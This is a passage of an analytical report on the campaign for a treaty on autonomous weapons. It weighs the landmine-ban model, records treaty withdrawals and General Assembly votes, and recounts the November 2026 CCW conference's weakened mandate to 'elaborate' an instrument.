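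Elsewhere, the paper cites the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as proof that treaties change norms. States negotiated both in Geneva disarmament bodies that worked by consensus, and China, Russia and the United States are parties to both. These treaties support the case for binding law but not for bypassing the major powers. The paper also omits the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 before armies were using the weapons regularly. The United States opposed that ban at first, then helped bring it about after securing a narrow text that covered only lasers designed to blind permanently. Consensus can work when a major power changes its mind, although the resulting rule may be weaker.

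### How well does the landmine model fit?

Critics had warned before 2022 that the campaign was copying the landmine and cluster munition campaigns too closely. A landmine is a type of object that a government can define and destroy, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and it may be on for one flight and off for the next. A simple line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons helped to stigmatise mines, but such a line is hard to draw for autonomy.

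The evidence of harm also differs. Campaigners against landmines had hospital data, photographs of amputees and survivors who could speak at conferences. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, since a blast wound looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. The mine campaign also drew on studies that questioned the weapon's military value. Armies, however, expect a great deal from autonomous weapons, including that they will keep working when an enemy jams the radio link and react faster than a human operator.

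By June 2022 the campaign had addressed some of these criticisms. It had replaced its demand for a ban with a call for prohibitions and regulations, which largely meets the first criticism because a general duty of human control does not depend on listing forbidden objects. Critics had also said that warnings about machines confusing civilians with soldiers would weaken as the technology improved. They recommended the argument from human dignity, which the campaign now relies on. Support among governments had also grown. In early 2020 the campaign counted only 30 states in favour of a ban, although that is a stricter test than the one used for the figure of 70.

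"The Way Forward" had no comparable answer on the military value of autonomous weapons. Governments gave up mines partly because they thought they could manage without them, and a state that expects autonomous weapons to decide its next war will be much harder to persuade.

### A treaty without the states that build the weapons

The most serious objection is that China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States could all stay outside a treaty made without their consent, which would then bind mostly states with few or no autonomous weapons. Members would accept limits on time, area and targets while their most likely enemies accepted none. States with dangerous neighbours would have a reason not to join, or to leave when a threat appeared. The rules might also be worse, because much of the proposed treaty concerns testing, predictability and the design of controls, and the governments with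 the most experience in these areas would be absent from the drafting. Once the treaty existed, the major powers could dismiss it as law made by others and write a looser standard of their own.

Human Rights Watch answers that an alternative process would be open to every state, and that users and producers sometimes take part. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. It adds that the nuclear-armed states' absence from the nuclear ban talks removed opposition to ambitious provisions. This second point partly supports the objection, since the absence of the states that would have had to disarm made it easy for the negotiators to agree.

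The better reply is that the CCW does not solve the problem, because the same powers can block a protocol there or refuse to join it afterwards. If they will not accept binding limits in any forum, the practical options are a treaty among willing states, a non-binding text, or nothing. The campaign's case for such a treaty depends largely on its expectation that the treaty would shift norms among states that do not join.

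*Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), by the political scientist Adam Bower, supports this. Bower examined the Mine Ban Treaty as a hard case because the strongest military powers had stayed out. He concluded that it had created a powerful social standard and widely changed the behaviour of both members and non-members such as the United States.

American conduct fitted that conclusion for many years. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that the United States never joined the treaty, yet it produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and became the largest funder of humanitarian mine clearance. Not all of this restraint can be due to the treaty. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), which tracks compliance for the campaigns against both weapons, says that American transfers of mines to Ukraine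 in 2024 broke a 32-year moratorium on exports. The moratorium therefore began in about 1992, five years before the treaty. Some of the restraint was due to the wider movement against mines, or to American decisions that had little to do with the movement or the treaty.

The restraint has since weakened. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the Biden-era limits and let commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate after a time, which the treaty also bans. Other non-members never showed much restraint. The Monitor reports that Russia and Myanmar use mines widely, and that both countries, along with India and South Korea, appear to be actively producing them. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high, according to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Not all of these casualties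 reflect new use, because Syria's share rose as refugees returned to already contaminated land.

The pattern for cluster munitions is similar. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026, all of them outside the treaty. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). But nobody has confirmed any use by the treaty's parties since states adopted it in 2008. On this evidence, the treaty has restrained its members very well and non-members at war much less.

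Keeping members has become harder. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty on 6 March 2025. The ICRC called this unprecedented, because no state had ever renounced a global humanitarian treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines.

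The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 parties before these departures, and two states had joined it that year, so it is far from collapse. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster munition treaty. But *The Way Forward* promises that binding law would bring "durability and certainty" in unstable times, and these governments left because of that instability. A treaty on autonomous weapons would most need members like these, which have capable armies and a real prospect of having to use them.

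Ukraine's case suggests how much a treaty's exit rules matter. Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in peacetime, and in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other parties rejected this because the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. A similar ban on wartime withdrawal in a treaty on autonomous weapons would hold members to their promises when keeping them was hardest. It would also give a government that feared war a reason to leave before one started, or never to join.

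## How far have the paper's proposals been carried out since 2022?

By November 2026 governments had taken most of the preparatory steps that Stop Killer Robots suggested in *The Way Forward*, though often in a weaker form. Neither of the paper's two routes to a treaty had led to negotiations. The most serious attempt to start them took place inside the CCW, the forum the campaign had urged governments to leave. That attempt ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

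### The four preparatory steps

The campaign had asked governments to arrange informal consultations, make a joint statement in the First Committee, host regional conferences and have ministers publicly commit to a treaty.

The joint statement was the first of the paper's proposals that states acted on, and the one they fell furthest short of fulfilling. Stop Killer Robots wanted it to "declare a common intention to begin negotiations" on a binding treaty. In October 2022 Austria read out a statement for 70 states, the same number that the paper had listed in favour of new law. The statement expressed concern about autonomy in weapons and called for appropriate rules and measures, but it did not announce negotiations or commit its signatories to a treaty.

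The regional conferences came much closer to what the campaign wanted. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Caribbean governments issued a similar declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African states did so in Freetown in April 2024. Later that month Austria hosted a worldwide conference in Vienna, which 144 states attended. It could have started an independent process, but it closed with a summary by the Austrian chair, and states did not sign a declaration that they would negotiate.

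The consultations took place at the UN in New York in May 2025, with 96 states present. They let governments outside the CCW take part, but the organisers did not set them up as a rival to the CCW talks in Geneva. The Dutch chair of the CCW expert group briefed participants on the group's mandate, which he called a "carefully crafted formula", according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

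Ministers have made commitments too, most visibly at a forum in New York in September 2026, which six governments co-sponsored with the ICRC, the UN human rights office and others. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) records that ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations on a binding instrument. They wanted the talks to begin at the CCW's Review Conference, whereas the paper had suggested using ministerial statements to prepare for leaving the CCW.

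There is no evidence that the paper caused any of this. Austria had proposed a negotiating mandate in 2018, and Costa Rica had joined the 23-state statement of March 2022, so both were pressing for new rules before the campaign published the paper.

### Four votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly had never adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons before 2023. It has since taken the subject up every year.

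| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW experts' text, with a view to future negotiations |
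| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations in the CCW |

The requests became more ambitious, while the majority stayed roughly the same size. The sponsors also changed little. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), that year's draft resolution, lists 21 sponsors, 14 of which had joined the March 2022 statement. The main change was that the United States voted against such a resolution for the first time in 2025.

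In the latest vote, on 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that asked the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering autonomous weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, described the vote in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

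The committee asked a different body, the CCW, to negotiate, and the CCW's parties were free to refuse. This was not a mandate for a treaty, since the committee did not convene a conference, set dates or adopt voting rules. All the opponents except North Korea are parties to the CCW, so four governments that had lost by 163 votes to five in New York could each block the same proposal in Geneva three weeks later.

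The wording also helps explain the large majority. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government could vote in favour without supporting binding law. It could also vote in favour because the resolution kept the subject in the CCW. The vote shows that very few states are willing to oppose negotiations openly. Nobody has yet put a treaty conference run by the General Assembly to a vote, so the number of states that would support one is still unknown.

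### How the campaign returned to the CCW

The campaign's opinion of the CCW was at its lowest just after *The Way Forward* came out. Ousman Noor called the CCW "a failed forum" in Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*, written after the experts' session of 25 to 29 July 2022. He said states that insisted on keeping the discussions there were "complicit in the deadlock".

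The session's chair, Flávio Soares Damico, had circulated a draft report with detailed conclusions on prohibitions and regulations. Almost every delegation engaged with it constructively, according to Noor, who was watching. Russia objected throughout. At 17:15 on Friday, the last day, after private talks with Russia and others, Damico produced a new draft with those sections deleted. Russia then refused any further amendment, even to correct the grammar, and the other delegations accepted the text at 22:00.

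In 2024 the campaign was still looking outside the CCW, and called for a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly. The CCW's annual meetings gave it little reason to reconsider. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project.

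The experts, however, were making progress. In 2023 the CCW's parties had told them to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". From 2024 their Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough as a basis for negotiations within the CCW. Two months later, 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, backed a working paper that Brazil and others submitted to the CCW (2025).

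Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the campaign, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that 76 states were ready by early September 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The group also counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general. The count of 76 is more useful because those states had endorsed a particular text and a next step, although some had not yet said that the result should be binding.

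Stop Killer Robots had adjusted its strategy by then. Its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, asked states to seek a mandate for a CCW protocol at the Review Conference in November and described the exact forum as "less important than starting the process itself". The campaign had earlier called supporters of the CCW complicit. The change is understandable, since the governments most willing to negotiate had spent three years working on a text in Geneva and none had offered to host talks elsewhere.

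The campaign also had reservations about that text. It complained that states had not addressed weapons that target people, and that their growing focus on compliance with existing law risked sidelining meaningful human control. It was willing to leave both problems to the negotiations.

In the same briefing, the campaign described a fallback that *The Way Forward* had not mentioned. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can write to the UN Secretary-General to propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must ask the other parties for their views. The UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agrees, so a single government cannot prevent the conference from meeting.

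The 70 parties that supported the rolling text were already enough in number. But many of them had also said that they wanted a "consensus outcome", and outvoting Russia and the United States takes more resolve than signing a joint statement. Article 8 also may not remove the veto altogether. It provides for states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that the final text also requires consensus.

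### From the expert report to the Review Conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. Løvold wrote in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that American and Russian delegates had spent the last session deleting or softening provisions that most states supported. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the report understated the group's progress but still judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 76 states had supported earlier versions, the latest from the start of the last session, so the tally does not show how many were content with the weaker text.

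In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a negotiating mandate. All of them except Brazil had joined the statement of March 2022. Under the proposal, an expert group open to all parties would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol before the end of that year. The proposal specified no prohibitions and left the content to be worked out from the experts' report. By 22 October, a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, was calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. The UK did not join them.

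The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the conference, circulated a compromise. He kept the aim of a draft protocol but allowed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots insisted on a single year of negotiations. Løvold quotes its warning that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or for an unspecified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". He also reports that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions, and voluntary guidelines instead of a protocol.

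### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Much of the drafting then took place in private. The fullest account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold is a committed supporter of a treaty, and he relies on what delegates told him for some details, including Russia's reasons.

By his account, a clear majority initially backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a similar figure of about 100.

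By Thursday evening the main terms of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and to produce an "instrument or instruments" instead of a "protocol". Others had qualified the purpose of the text so heavily that it would mostly clarify or codify existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

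On Friday afternoon a new draft provided for a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Reuters also saw Russia object repeatedly that day, and Russian and American delegates gather around the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, as the official deadline approached.

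The states that wanted a treaty then made concessions in stages. They dropped "framework", later replaced the protocol with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up that presumption. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

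In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, Thöni confirmed the change of verb, explaining that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate". Løvold is the source for the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions". Thöni still expected the coming talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it permits subject to regulation, so the two-part design may survive without the phrase.

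The majority could have refused to make these concessions, but the experts' mandate was about to expire, and without agreement the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons. Brazil had co-sponsored the October proposal, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters on the Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."

### A significant achievement or a watered-down mandate?

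The parties agreed to elaborate the instrument by 2028. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". She conceded that the result could be viewed positively or negatively, because António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted states to launch negotiations on a binding agreement in 2026. Stop Killer Robots described the result as a "watered-down mandate" that did not set out a clear path towards a binding instrument.

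Nakamitsu has a reasonable case if one compares the decision with earlier ones. In 2021 the parties told the experts to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument". They have now agreed to produce the instrument itself, with a target date. The verb matters less than those arguing over it think. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted the treaty five years later.

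But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's parties have not decided whether they are writing a protocol or a set of guidelines, and they must decide by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore take part for two years and still refuse to make the result binding. The decision also leaves the outcome unspecified, and the campaign told states in October to reject any such mandate. The campaign's description is more accurate on the central question of binding law.

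Other supporters of a treaty went further and called for a new forum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue new rules outside the CCW. Both published their appeals on 21 November, within hours of the decision. Neither named a government ready to host talks or sponsor a General Assembly mandate.

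The new mandate may make it harder to find a government willing to lead a treaty process outside the CCW. Canada and Norway launched their processes on landmines and cluster munitions after the CCW had plainly failed to agree on a ban. This time, a hesitant government can say it would rather wait until 2028 because the CCW is working on an instrument.
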